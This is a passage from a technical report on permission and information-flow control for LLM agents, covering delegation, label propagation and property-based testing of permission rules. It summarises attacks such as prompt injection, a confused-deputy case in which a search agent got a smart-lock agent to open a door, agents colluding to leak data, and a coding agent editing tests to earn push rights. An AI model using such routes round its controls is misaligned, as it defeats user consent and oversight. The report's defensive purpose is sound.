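Ibrahim and Li prove that their system never grants access to an agent unless these conditions hold. An administrator can cut off every agent further down a chain by removing one delegation, as long as no other chain reaches them. Niyikiza's draft has no comparable way to cancel a single token and relies on short lifetimes instead. The graph's drawback is that every check needs the central system. In tests with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, although adding agents to the largest models roughly doubled the average time.

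The proof shows that every agent can do only what some person may do, but it doesn't show that each agent has no more authority than the one before it. The following counterexample is original to this report and uses the published rules. Suppose Alice can view projects X and Y and delegates to a planner whose only session is in X. The planner delegates to a reader with a session in Y. The reader can view Y because a valid chain connects it to Alice and its session is in the right scope. The planner can't view Y, so C(reader) ⊆ C(planner) fails.

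As with subagents in Claude Code, this is a mistake unless a person approved the extra authority. If the planner could create the reader's session itself, it could use the reader to get around its own limits.

The conditions also require only that some person has permission. An agent that works for both Alice and Bob and has sessions in both scopes could therefore open Bob's files while doing a task for Alice. Ibrahim and Li leave each organization to define what counts as a narrower scope, so a developer who wants attenuation at every step has to add a comparison of scopes.

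### When two delegates pool their authority

Even when every link in a chain narrows authority, two delegates can together do something that neither can do alone. Suppose a coordinator can read customer records and send email. To limit the risk, it lets one agent only read the records and another only send email. Each agent has fewer permissions than the coordinator, so both links satisfy attenuation. But if the first agent passes a record to the second, the pair can email it to anyone, just as the coordinator could.

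Attenuation limits the calls such a pair can make. If C(a) and C(b) both lie within C(parent), then C(a) ∪ C(b) does too, so two delegates of one parent can't make any call that the parent couldn't. Delegates of different parents can together exceed either parent. In both cases the harm comes from data that passes between the agents, which the sets don't record because they list only the calls each agent may make.

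*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among phone apps, where it is called collusion. An app that can read a password but can't access the internet sends the password to an app that can. The paper distinguishes this from the confused deputy problem, in which an agent with little authority persuades a more powerful one to act for it. In the paper's demonstration, a web search agent from an untrusted source asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and it did. The search agent never had permission to unlock the door, so a check of its permissions would have found nothing wrong.

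Niyikiza's tokens can stop the attack on the door. If the lock agent has no standing authority and acts only under a token from the requester, the search agent would need a token that covers unlocking, and it has none. The tokens don't stop collusion, because reading the record and sending the email are both permitted calls.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to control flows between agents. It is a mandatory access control system, meaning that a central policy decides what every agent may do. SEAgent graphs how information moves among users, agents, tools and databases during a task, and its rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule blocks an email if highly sensitive personal data has reached the agent sending it, even through other agents. Another prevents an untrusted agent from causing any tool call that isn't low-risk, whether directly or by asking another agent.

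The evidence for SEAgent is stronger for single agents than for groups. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks between agents and worked through a case study based on the door example. They switched off the policy rules in their performance tests with several agents, so those tests don't show how often the rules would block legitimate teamwork.

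SEAgent also depends on complete rules and accurate labels. If no rule matches an action, SEAgent allows it. The labels on agents and tools don't change during a task. Each tool call gets its own node in the graph, so if one agent writes a customer record to a file and another reads the file, the graph as described has no path from the write to the read. SEAgent would catch the leak only if the read triggered a rule on its own.

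A developer could also apply combination rules to groups. If several agents can exchange data, the system would take the join of their capabilities and require the same approvals as for a single agent with all of those capabilities. In Nucleus's terms, suppose one agent can read private files, a second can fetch web pages, and a third can push code. The join includes all three capability groups, so the third agent would need approval before pushing. This detects the combination without tracking each piece of data, but it produces more prompts as the group grows. If every agent in a company can message every other, one agent with web access could force approvals on all of them. Parisel's distance threshold, which determines which contacts count as influence, is one way to keep the groups smaller.

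## Authority that changes during a session

The sets of permitted calls in a delegation chain don't record what the agents have read. An agent with an email tool is riskier after it has opened a payroll file and a stranger's web page. A permission system can account for this by recording what the agent reads and using that record in its decisions. If the system never deletes entries from the record, and a new entry never adds permissions, the agent's authority can't grow during the session. Usable systems need exceptions to this rule, but badly designed exceptions can undo it.

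### Labels that only rise

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that attaches two labels to its data. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have tampered with the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines several items, the result is untrusted if any item is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every item may read the result. For example, combining a document for Ana, Ben and Carl with one for Ben, Carl and Dee produces a text that only Ben and Carl may read.

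Both rules are joins in an order where higher means more restricted. The context label ℓ is the join of the labels of everything in the agent's conversation, so reading another item can only raise ℓ or leave it unchanged.

Suppose each action a has a limit π_a, the highest context label at which the agent may take it without asking. The actions open to the agent are:

Open(ℓ) = {a : ℓ ⊑ π_a}

If ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ and an action is open at ℓ′, then ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ ⊑ π_a, so the action is also open at ℓ. Therefore:

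ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ ⟹ Open(ℓ′) ⊆ Open(ℓ)

This still holds if an action has several limits and the context has to satisfy only one. It fails for rules that require the agent to have read something. For example, "merge only after reading the test results" allows a previously forbidden merge once the results are added to the record.

### A five-step session

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an agent send data if either the context is trusted or every recipient may read the data. The first condition permits some disclosures of private data. They reason that if no untrusted content could have influenced the decision to send, the user probably intended the disclosure.

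Suppose Ana asks an agent to compare a pay file with published salaries and email a summary to Carl, an outside consultant. Only Ana and Ben may read the file. If neither condition holds, the system asks Ana.

| Step | Decision | Context label afterwards | Decision about a new email to Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | trusted; anyone may read | allow |
| 1. Read the pay file | allow | trusted; Ana and Ben | allow |
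| 2. Fetch a web page | allow | untrusted; Ana and Ben | ask |
| 3. Save a draft | allow | untrusted; Ana and Ben | ask |
| 4. Try to email the draft to Carl | ask | untrusted; Ana and Ben | ask |
| 5. Ana approves and the email goes out | allow once | untrusted; Ana and Ben | ask |

Reading only the file or only the web page would not have triggered the question. Like the three-capability rule in portcullis, this check applies to a combination, but it depends on what the agent has actually read. An email to Ben would need no approval at any step, because he is allowed to read the pay file.

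Fetching a page can also leak data, so *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) treats every web request as an outgoing message. Flowsh is a command shell that tracks labels while an agent's commands run. It allows step 2 because the context is still trusted when the request leaves, but a second fetch would need approval.

### What Nucleus claims about labels

Nucleus is stricter about confidential data. Once a session has read Secret data, it may not write to any destination below Secret, even if the context is trusted. If the pay file were Secret and Carl's inbox were below Secret, Nucleus would block the email from step 1 onward. The table lists Nucleus's documented claims and their stated limits.

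| Subject | Statement | Evidence | What the claim doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining labels | the join is commutative, associative and idempotent, with the bottom label as identity | Lean and Kani | that the running system assigns labels correctly |
| Taint | join(x, Deterministic) = x and join(OpaqueExternal, x) = OpaqueExternal; the session's recorded taint never decreases | Lean and Kani for the join, plus a runtime rule | that an attacker can't compromise the agent |
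| Integrity | Adversarial ⊓ b = Adversarial for every level b | Lean | that the system will detect adversarial content |
| Confidentiality | Secret ⊔ b = Secret for every level b | Lean | that secrets get the right label at their source |
| Outgoing data | Secret data can't reach a Public or Internal destination through the Nucleus runtime | 21 unit tests and a compile-time test | that every source has the right label |

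Deterministic is the bottom and OpaqueExternal the top of a scale for how data was produced. The integrity row uses a meet because Nucleus puts Adversarial at the bottom of its integrity scale, whereas Costa and colleagues put untrusted data at the top. Both systems treat a mixture of trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. But a developer who used the join on Nucleus's integrity scale would let one trusted source make the mixture trusted.

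The proofs in the first four rows cover combining two labels. The running code must also change the session's record only by raising it, or the record could fall. Nucleus documents this as a runtime rule with one exception, the function `reset_session_ceiling`, which requires human authority. The "ceiling" is the highest taint recorded so far, not a limit on what the agent may do.

### Why checking each state is not enough

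Suppose a developer tests the session with Carl by checking each state separately. The test requires that whenever the agent sends an email, the context is trusted or every recipient is an allowed reader. After step 3, the agent calls a maintenance function that resets every label to "trusted; anyone may read", and then emails Carl. Every state passes the test, even though the agent has sent the pay data without approval.

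In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) used an example of this kind against the Bell-LaPadula model, then the most widely accepted basis for verifying secure systems. In the model, a state is secure if nobody has read or write access to data above their clearance, no untrusted program reads at one level while writing at a lower one, and a table of permissions lists every current access. A system is secure if all its states are.

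McLean's example, System Z, responds to any access request by downgrading every user and object to the lowest level, adding the permission to the table, and granting access. Each new state meets all three conditions, because nothing remains above anyone's clearance, but everyone can access everything.

Some defenders replied that the model implicitly prohibited changing the security level of an object in use. McLean answered that the published model contained no such prohibition and that one of its example rules would have violated one. He added that prohibiting such changes would make a model too restrictive to be practical.

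People had trusted the model partly because of a proof of its "Basic Security Theorem", which gives conditions on a system's steps that keep every state secure. McLean had already shown in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that people can prove the theorem for models that are obviously not secure. The theorem counts a step as secure if it leads to a secure state, so proving it can't reveal a bad definition of "secure state".

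McLean proposed restricting the steps as well. Under his definitions, a single step can't both change security levels and grant an access, which rules out System Z. He was still uneasy because anyone could lower an object's level while nobody was using it, and the model had no security officer to control such changes. He also warned that freely lowering a program's current level causes problems if the program has memory. A language model has this kind of memory, since the text it has read stays in its context after a label reset.

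The test of Ana's session is missing the condition that ℓ_i ⊑ ℓ_{i+1} for every pair of consecutive states. The same test has to cover the reader lists, because adding Carl to the pay file's readers would let the email through too.

### Approvals, declassification and resets

An approval can permit one action without changing any label. Kim and colleagues' Flowsh lets a person approve a network request from a particular context label to a particular destination, for one command only. File changes wait in a staging area until the command finishes. If any change violates the policy, the person accepts or rejects all of that command's changes together, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent. Accepted files keep their restrictive labels.

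Endorsement has a longer effect than approval of a single action, because it changes a label from untrusted to trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a harmless email lists ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential action. Without endorsement, the agent needs ten approvals. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again. But the user then sees none of the actions in advance, so a hidden instruction that they miss in an email could take effect.

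Declassification, the equivalent for confidentiality, makes data available to more readers. Kolluri and colleagues leave it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, which a person can judge better from the individual action. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) does include label changes, triggered by an explicit authorization request. For integrity, Nucleus allows data to move from Untrusted to Trusted after human review or deterministic verification, but not after sanitization alone.

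Some exceptions do not require a person. Costa and colleagues use a separate language model without tools to answer a restricted question about untrusted text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may let the agent act on the answer because a yes or no carries only one bit. The label records the type of answer but not the number of answers, since the join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label. Twenty questions could therefore give an attacker twenty bits of influence under the same label. To limit this, a developer needs to count the answers separately.

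Starting a new session is safe only if the agent's memory is erased along with the labels. Otherwise, an agent could save the pay data to a file, start a new session and read the file back with a clean label. Flowsh prevents this by storing labels with the files. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a similar leak through shared notes, in which a research agent saves one scientist's preferred methods and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work to a colleague.

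Renewing a budget also raises authority. If Ana grants $10 a day until Friday, her original grant covers each renewal. If she grants $10 in total and a script adds another $10 at midnight, nobody with authority has approved the increase.

### Earning authority under a fixed ceiling

In Zhang and Zhang's design, active authority can change but cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. Reductions are always allowed. Any other change requires the evidence specified in the grant, even if the agent only swaps one right for another.

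Suppose a coding agent may read and edit files, and its ceiling also includes pushing code. The grant allows pushes after ten successful test runs. If the agent can edit the tests, it can produce that evidence itself. Zhang and Zhang show that if a session can produce all the evidence needed for every increase in authority, their method can't guarantee any limit below the ceiling. For security purposes, the user should assume that this agent can push from the start. Requiring an outside reviewer's signature could prevent pushes until the reviewer signs.

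The same reasoning applies to products that unlock more autonomy after good performance. If an agent can generate the performance record that unlocks each level, the security guarantee is no better than the guarantee at the highest level the agent can reach. Some frameworks remove the last limit after enough good performance, which leaves no fixed ceiling.

Evidence accumulates, so an agent's authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing rights that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the usual exposure but doesn't improve the guarantee, because the agent can earn the rights again. The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. If a change of model provider isn't on the list, it suspends the grant even when the permitted actions stay the same.

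Zhang and Zhang report no experiments, so there are no figures for how well the design works. They propose measuring four things:

- how often a grant survives a change
- how often a changed agent exceeds the original effects
- how often a harmless change suspends a grant
- how often users must authorize the agent again

The proof covers actions but not the information that passes between them. The ceiling may permit both reading the pay file and sending an email, which together could leak pay data, so this design also needs labels on the data.

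### Naming the grant

The earlier session formula allowed authority to rise whenever a human grant occurred between two steps. That is too loose, because Ana's approval of one email would also allow a reset of every label. A stricter formula must require each increase to be covered by a specific grant.

Let A_i be the set of actions the agent may take at step i without asking. Let G_i be the set of actions that recorded, unexpired grants release between steps i and i + 1. Then:

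∀ i: A_{i+1} ⊆ A_i ∪ G_i

The formula requires every newly available action to come from a named grant. When Ana approves the email to Carl, G_i contains only that email, and the permission ends once it is sent. System Z violates the formula because its downgrades make actions available that no grant covers. Earned authority satisfies the formula if the original grant specifies the ceiling and the evidence required. A rule such as "merge only after reading the test results" can satisfy it in the same way.

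To check the formula, a program needs specific records:

| Reason for the increase | What the grant has to name |
|---|---|
| Approval | the action, its content and its recipient |
| Endorsement or declassification | the data, its old label and its new label |
| Session reset | the session and the memory that the system cleared |
| Budget renewal | the amount and the schedule |
| Earned authority | the ceiling, the required evidence and the changes the grant survives |

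The formula guarantees that someone authorized each increase, but not that they thought about it. According to an Anthropic figure cited by Kim and colleagues, users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and become less attentive as prompts accumulate. A system that prompts users too often may therefore satisfy the formula without giving them much control.

### What rising labels cost

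Once a session's label has risen, it may block harmless actions for the rest of the session. Researchers call this label creep. Costa and colleagues measured its effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, in runs without attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Task group | No label checks | Basic agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
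| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |

The checks caused this loss but stopped every attack, whereas 152 attacks had succeeded against the basic agent without them, by the researchers' own count. The basic agent lost nothing on travel tasks, because many of them use tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context.

FIDES recovers some of the lost work by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, so the context label doesn't rise. GPT-4o sometimes used the variables badly, which limited how many travel tasks FIDES completed. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent can also read the untrusted results and return a labeled result that the main model can't inspect without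 raising its own label.

Kolluri and colleagues consider comparisons like the one in the table unfair to labels, because they count a blocked action as a failure but let the unprotected agent act without approval. Many real products ask before consequential actions. Using o3-mini, they measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish with no human approvals:

- an agent that must ask before every consequential action: 24.3%
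- a basic agent with labels: 35.5%
- FIDES: 50.1%
- their own agent, Prudentia, which plans around the label rules: 59.1%

By this measure, labels let an agent do more work unattended. The comparison assumes that an action needs no approval once it passes the label check. Kolluri and colleagues accept this assumption only for security, because a label doesn't show whether the model has misunderstood the task.

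Flowsh has a similar tradeoff. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that an action is safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. When nobody could approve anything, no attack on Flowsh succeeded, and it completed more tasks than any other tested defense that also stopped every attack. The office-type set had only 17 tasks.

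Many blocks are unnecessary because the restricted data had no effect on the later action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested 140 scenarios of this kind. FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of them. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, which tries to determine which data influenced an action, raised one. In another 14 scenarios, where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time, compared with nine for FIDES.

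*Sightline* (2026) also estimates influence, and drops the labels of inputs that seem to have had no influence. It removed half of the label creep at an episode miss rate of 3.9%, and none of 34 attack calls got past an integrity policy. With this method, an action can have a less restrictive label than the one before it, so authority can rise between actions without a grant, and the session formula no longer fits. A developer could instead require each output's label to be at or above the label of every input that influenced it, but the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

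Developers can also reduce label creep by dividing work among agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this on thousands of randomly generated tasks, without a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. Using more agents reduced that share, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and label creep remained even in an ideal arrangement where agents exchanged data only when the task required it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to lower labels.

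## Property-based tests for ordered permissions

Tier inclusion, attenuation and the session formula are meant to hold for every setting, delegation or session. An ordinary unit test checks one example that a programmer thought of, while property-based testing checks a general claim against many randomly generated examples. This can't prove the claim, but a single failure gives the developer a counterexample that refutes it.

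The developer writes a property, which is a function that checks whether the claim holds for given inputs, and a generator, which produces random inputs. A testing library, such as QuickCheck for Haskell or proptest for Rust, then runs the property on perhaps 256 inputs. If one fails, the library shrinks it by trying simpler versions, keeping any that still fail, and stopping when it can't simplify further.

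### A test of tier inclusion

In pseudocode, the most direct test of tier inclusion is:

```
property tier_inclusion(s, t):
    if not (s <= t): discard this pair
    for each operation a:
        assert decision(s, a) <= decision(t, a)

run tier_inclusion on 256 random pairs (s, t)
```

In portcullis, capability settings give each of 12 operations one of three levels. The decision is deny if the operation is at Never, ask if the combination rule requires approval, and allow otherwise. The test can fail on these settings because an agent that gains web access may have to start asking before it pushes code.

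The first failing pair would probably be hard to read, with many operations on in both settings. The library would lower one level at a time and check whether the test still fails. It would end with a pair such as this:

- lower setting: pushing at LowRisk, everything else at Never
- higher setting: pushing, file reading and page fetching at LowRisk, everything else at Never

Lowering any remaining level would make the failure disappear, so the developer can see that the combination of these three operations causes it.

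### How the generator affects the result

The probabilities and counts for this example are original calculations from portcullis's published definitions, not results from the Nucleus project. They assume the generator picks each level with equal probability.

If the generator picks s and t independently, each operation has nine possible pairs of levels. In six of them, s's level is no higher than t's. The settings are ordered only if this holds for all 12 operations, which has probability (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.8%. The test discards the rest, so 256 cases yield about two usable pairs of settings. About 14% of runs would have no usable pairs and would pass without comparing anything.

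The usual remedy is to build ordered pairs directly. The generator picks two settings, a and b, and the test uses their meet as the lower setting and b as the higher one:

```
property tier_inclusion(a, b):
    low  = meet(a, b)
    high = b
    assert low <= high
    for each operation x:
        assert decision(low, x) <= decision(high, x)
```

Every pair is now usable. The first assertion catches a faulty meet function, which could otherwise produce unordered pairs. Shrinking also works better because the library simplifies a and b and then rebuilds the pair, which keeps the simplified settings ordered.

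About 23% of these pairs expose the combination rule. An operation is on in the higher setting with probability 2/3, and in the lower one with probability 4/9, because it must be on in both a and b. Two things have to happen:

- The lower setting has at least one of the three sending operations on. The probability is 1 − (5/9)³ ≈ 83%.
- The higher setting has both private-data and web access, and the lower one lacks at least one of them. The probability is about 86% − 57% ≈ 28%.

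| Generator | Usable pairs in 256 | Pairs that expose the violation | Chance that one run finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent settings, discarding unordered pairs | about 2 | about 0.5 | 42% |
| lower setting built as a meet | 256 | about 60 | practically 100% |

If the test checked one random operation per pair instead of all 12, it would detect the violation in only about 3% of the meet-built pairs.

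Developers have had the same difficulty with other ordered structures. Hoare (2020) notes that some random tests in *pergola*, a Rust library for sets with joins, are less effective because maps and sets mostly produce unordered elements. One test of security labels on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, needs a random label that two other labels may both flow into, a condition that is difficult to satisfy according to a comment in the code.

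portcullis has a similar risk in the operations that developers can add to the 12 core ones. Each added operation has a name, and if the generator makes up random names, two settings will almost never share one. Most pairs with added operations would then be incomparable. Drawing the names from a short fixed list avoids this. These tests matter because, according to comments in portcullis, property tests are the only automated check on the lattice laws for added operations.

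When rules match text, the generator has to produce suitable actions as well as settings. Random strings almost never start with `git push`, so a test of Claude Code's rules should build commands from the patterns in those rules and then vary them. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that independently generated policies, data and requests tended to refer to users or attributes that didn't exist, so the tests mostly ran error-handling code. Cedar's main generator therefore first creates a schema that defines the types of data, then data that fits the schema, and then policies and requests that use the data.

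Policies generated this way rarely cause errors, so a second generator also produces conditions with type errors. Disselkoen and colleagues had hoped to use only the second generator, because their testing tool steers inputs toward code that hasn't run yet. But the first generator produced more complicated inputs and found bugs faster, so they kept both.

### The missing property

Nucleus already had many tests when its proofs showed that the combination rule isn't monotone. According to its README in March 2026, it had 130 property tests of complete permission settings, each run on 256 random cases, for a total of 33,280.

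The laws that portcullis lists as property-tested are commutativity, associativity, idempotence and absorption of the lattice operations, plus attenuation in delegation. Monotonicity of the combination rule isn't on the list, so even a million cases of each listed test would not have checked it. A test for monotonicity would have had a 93% chance of finding the violation within five runs, even with the wasteful generator. The most likely explanation for the missed violation is that nobody had written that test.

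Portcullis's unit tests already contained the counterexample. One test in *capability.rs* asserts that the combination rule applies to a setting with file reading, web access and pushing. The next turns web access off and asserts that the rule no longer applies. The second setting is below the first, and both can push, so together the tests show that tier inclusion fails. Both tests pass because each describes what the programmer intended, and no test compares the two settings.

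The meet that adds missing approvals breaks the idempotence law on that list, a ∧ a = a. About 82% of uniformly random settings have all three capability groups on. If these settings start without approvals, a test comparing complete settings would fail almost immediately. The passing tests must therefore check something narrower, such as capability levels alone, settings that already have the approvals, or settings with the rule switched off. A developer has to read the test to know which law it supports.

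AI can help find properties to test. MATS, an AI safety research program, describes an agent that infers properties that code should satisfy and then tests them. The agent found bugs in the Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, though the researchers validated the results extensively by hand before reporting them. An agent would not have needed to infer the monotonicity law for Nucleus, because the project's plan for formal methods already stated it in one line. A test of that line would have shown that the law was false.

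### Testing only neighboring settings

Portcullis has a finite number of capability settings, so a developer could check tier inclusion for all of them. Each operation has six ordered pairs of levels, which gives 6¹² = 2,176,782,336 ordered pairs of settings, but most of these comparisons are unnecessary.

Two settings are neighbors if they differ in one operation by one level. For any ordered pair of settings, a program can get from the lower to the higher by raising one operation by one level at a time, in at most 24 steps. Each step moves between neighbors, so checking every neighboring pair proves tier inclusion for every ordered pair, as it does for a chain of tiers.

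To count the neighboring pairs, choose one of 12 operations, one of two steps between levels, and any levels for the other 11 operations:

12 × 2 × 3¹¹ = 4,251,528

This is 512 times fewer than the full number of ordered pairs, and an ordinary computer can check them all quickly. For portcullis's combination rule, the check would find 160,056 violations, or 3.8% of the neighboring pairs. They all arise when the agent can already send data and has only one of private-data access and web access, and the step turns on the first operation from the other group.

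A developer could reduce the work further by treating LowRisk and Always as a single "on" level, which leaves 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 neighboring pairs. However, this assumes the code treats the two levels alike, so it would hide the earlier mistake of testing whether page fetching equals LowRisk.

Rust's developers exhaustively test a different kind of permission, which determines how pointers may access memory. Their tests generate every combination of permission and "accessed" flag instead of sampling. This isn't possible for portcullis's complete settings because they also contain file paths, shell commands and spending limits. A developer can check the finite part exhaustively and use random tests for the rest.

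### How rare a bug can be and still escape

A passing random test limits how common a bug can be among the generated inputs. If a fraction p of those inputs trigger the bug, n independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of generated inputs that trigger the bug | Missed by 64 cases | Missed by 256 cases | Missed by 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
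| 1% | 53% | 8% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 77% | practically 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.97% | 37% |

Repeated runs test more cases if each run uses new random inputs. The developers of Cargo, Rust's package manager, warn that their random tests can pass even when there is a problem. Some of these tests failed only long after a bug was introduced, while someone was making a different change.

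These percentages apply to the generator's inputs, not to those an agent will produce. An attacker who knows about a bug can trigger it every time, even if random testing would need a million attempts to find it. If the generator can never produce the input that triggers the bug, such as a path through a symbolic link, no number of cases will reveal it.

When a test fails, developers should keep the input. The portcullis package includes a folder named `proptest-regressions`, where proptest saves failing cases and reruns them before trying new ones. Otherwise, a rare failure might not recur in the next run, which may generate different inputs.

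### Random sessions

Session invariants need sequences of actions, because a bug may appear only after several steps. A stateful property test generates a list of commands, runs them one at a time and checks the invariant after each. For the rule that every increase in authority must come from a named grant, the test could be:

```
property increases_need_grants(commands):
    session = new session
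    for each command c:
        before  = open_actions(session)
        granted = actions that c releases, if c is a human grant
        run c in session
        assert open_actions(session) is within before + granted
```

In the earlier pay file example, the maintenance function that resets every label fails this test as soon as it runs, even if the agent never sends an email, because it restores the agent's right to email Carl without asking.

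Longer sessions are much more likely to expose the bug. Suppose the generator chooses uniformly among eight commands, including reading the pay file, fetching a page and the faulty reset. A three-command session exposes the bug only if it consists of the two reads followed by the reset, which has a probability of 0.4%. A 20-command session exposes it about 50% of the time, a figure also calculated for this report. Shrinking then deletes the irrelevant commands, leaving only the two reads and the reset.

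The generator also has to produce human grants, budget renewals and expired permissions. If it produces only ordinary tool calls, the test never reaches the code that is allowed to raise authority, which is where an error is most likely to matter.

Running several agents at once adds another source of bugs. For example, two child agents might both check a shared budget before either records its spending. Concurrent runs are hard to repeat, so developers often simulate them. The tests for one Rust storage library, which appear on Mozilla's code search site Searchfox, generate up to 999 actions and up to three threads. They change the recorded thread number without starting real threads, so a failing sequence fails again when rerun. A simulation of agents could alternate their budget checks and payments in the same way.

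### Comparing two implementations

Differential testing runs the same random inputs through two implementations, usually a simple reference model and the production code, and reports any disagreement. The developer doesn't have to work out the right decision for each input, because the reference model supplies it.

Cedar's developers wrote their model in Lean and their production code in Rust. As Disselkoen and colleagues report, the Lean model has about a tenth as many lines as the Rust code, partly because it leaves out optimizations and detailed error messages. It is still fast enough for testing, with a median decision time of 6 microseconds compared with 10 for Rust. The developers also wrote ordinary property tests for parts without a model, such as the parser that reads policy text. By 2024 the two methods had found 21 bugs:

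| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers agree on a policy with conditions | 6 |
| Rust and Lean authorizers agree on several policies without conditions | 0 |
| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| printing a policy and reading it back leaves it unchanged | 6 |
| the same, after also reformatting the text | 2 |
| the parser handles random bytes safely | 0 |
| policies that the validator accepts cause no type errors | 3 |

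Cedar's authorizer decides requests, and its validator checks policies against the schema. Tests with conditions found all six authorizer bugs, while the tests that focused on combining permit and forbid policies found no bugs. Claude Code's problems with symbolic links also came from matching a rule to a request, not from combining rules. Another eight of Cedar's bugs involved converting policies to text and back, which can change what a policy permits even if the decision function is correct.

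One bug was in a third-party package that Cedar used to parse IP addresses, and it eventually led the developers to write their own parser. They found four more bugs, all in the validator, while building the formal model and proving properties about it.

The testing has since grown. In 2024 Cedar's developers ran each test for six hours a day. *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) reports that the differential tests now run for about 12 hours each night, and that the project releases a version only if the differential and property tests pass. AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a talk by a leader of AWS's formal-verification teams, reports about 100 million differential tests a night. Cedar's developers also keep a large set of generated test cases, which Käldström says made it feasible to rewrite the authorizer in Go.

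Käldström reports that the methods found at least 21 bugs and missed nine others. If those are all the known bugs in the parts under test, the methods caught about 70%. This is a good result for automated testing, but a project with an unusually thorough process still shipped or nearly shipped bugs that its random tests missed.

Two implementations can give the same results and both be wrong. If the Rust code and Lean model for Nucleus both contained the combination rule, they would match on every decision, including the ones that violate tier inclusion. As of June 2026, Nucleus still listed a full differential test of its permission engine as planned.

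A small differential test already in the project illustrates the problem. Nucleus converts GitHub repository and branch names into identifiers for its agents, and random tests confirm that the production code gives the same result as a separate copy used for proofs. But both versions convert `a/b` and `a-b` to `a-b`, so two different branches can receive the same identifier. The developers documented this collision and added a regression test for it. They consider it acceptable because Nucleus grants access according to the original, verified names, not the identifiers.

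### Testing the tests with deliberate errors

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite would detect a mistake. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, and the developer may need another test. Nucleus runs this kind of check before accepting changes to its code, and a surviving mutant blocks the change.

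The table applies four possible mutants to portcullis's combination rule. This original analysis covers only the nine unit tests in *capability.rs*, so other tests in the project may catch mutants that these miss. The other columns are invariants that the correct rule satisfies. "Checks never fall" means raising capabilities never removes a required approval, and "full coverage" means every active sending operation needs approval when all three groups are present.

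| Mutant | Rule never adds authority | Checks never fall | Full coverage | Nine unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never require approval | survives | survives | caught | caught |
| count web access only if it equals LowRisk | survives | caught | caught | survives |
| forget to require approval for shell commands | survives | survives | caught | survives |
| require approval when any two groups are present | survives | survives | survives | caught |

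The first mutant disables the protection completely, which makes tier inclusion true. If tier inclusion were the only test, the broken code would pass and the correct code would fail. The last mutant satisfies all three invariants because it is stricter than intended. To catch it, a developer needs either a property that limits approval prompts, such as requiring approval only when all three groups are present, or the existing unit test for a setting without web access.

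Mutation testing also works on policies. A tool can delete a deny rule, change deny to ask, widen a pattern or remove a condition, and then rerun the tests. A tier inclusion test will catch some of these changes. If the tool deletes "deny push" from a cautious tier but not from the trusting tier, the cautious tier may now allow pushes that the trusting tier denies, which violates tier inclusion. If the tool deletes the rule from the trusting tier, or from both, tier inclusion still holds and the mutant survives. Catching those changes requires tests of the absolute requirement, such as "no tier may push to the main branch".

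Some surviving mutants are harmless. If one rule denies every `aws` command and another denies `aws s3 ls`, deleting the second changes no decision. A developer has to review such mutants by hand, but the review can also reveal rules that are safe to remove.

### The CellOS tests

CellOS has a suite of property tests in its Rust package `cellos-core`. They check that a conclusion, such as which web host a connection reached, is never stronger than its evidence allows. CellOS calls this kind of conclusion "authority". It isn't a permission, but the tests have a similar purpose to tests of permissions. Each conclusion has a confidence and a tier from 0 to 4. The confidence may not exceed the highest confidence among the inputs, and the tier may not exceed the lowest ceiling among the kinds of rules applied.

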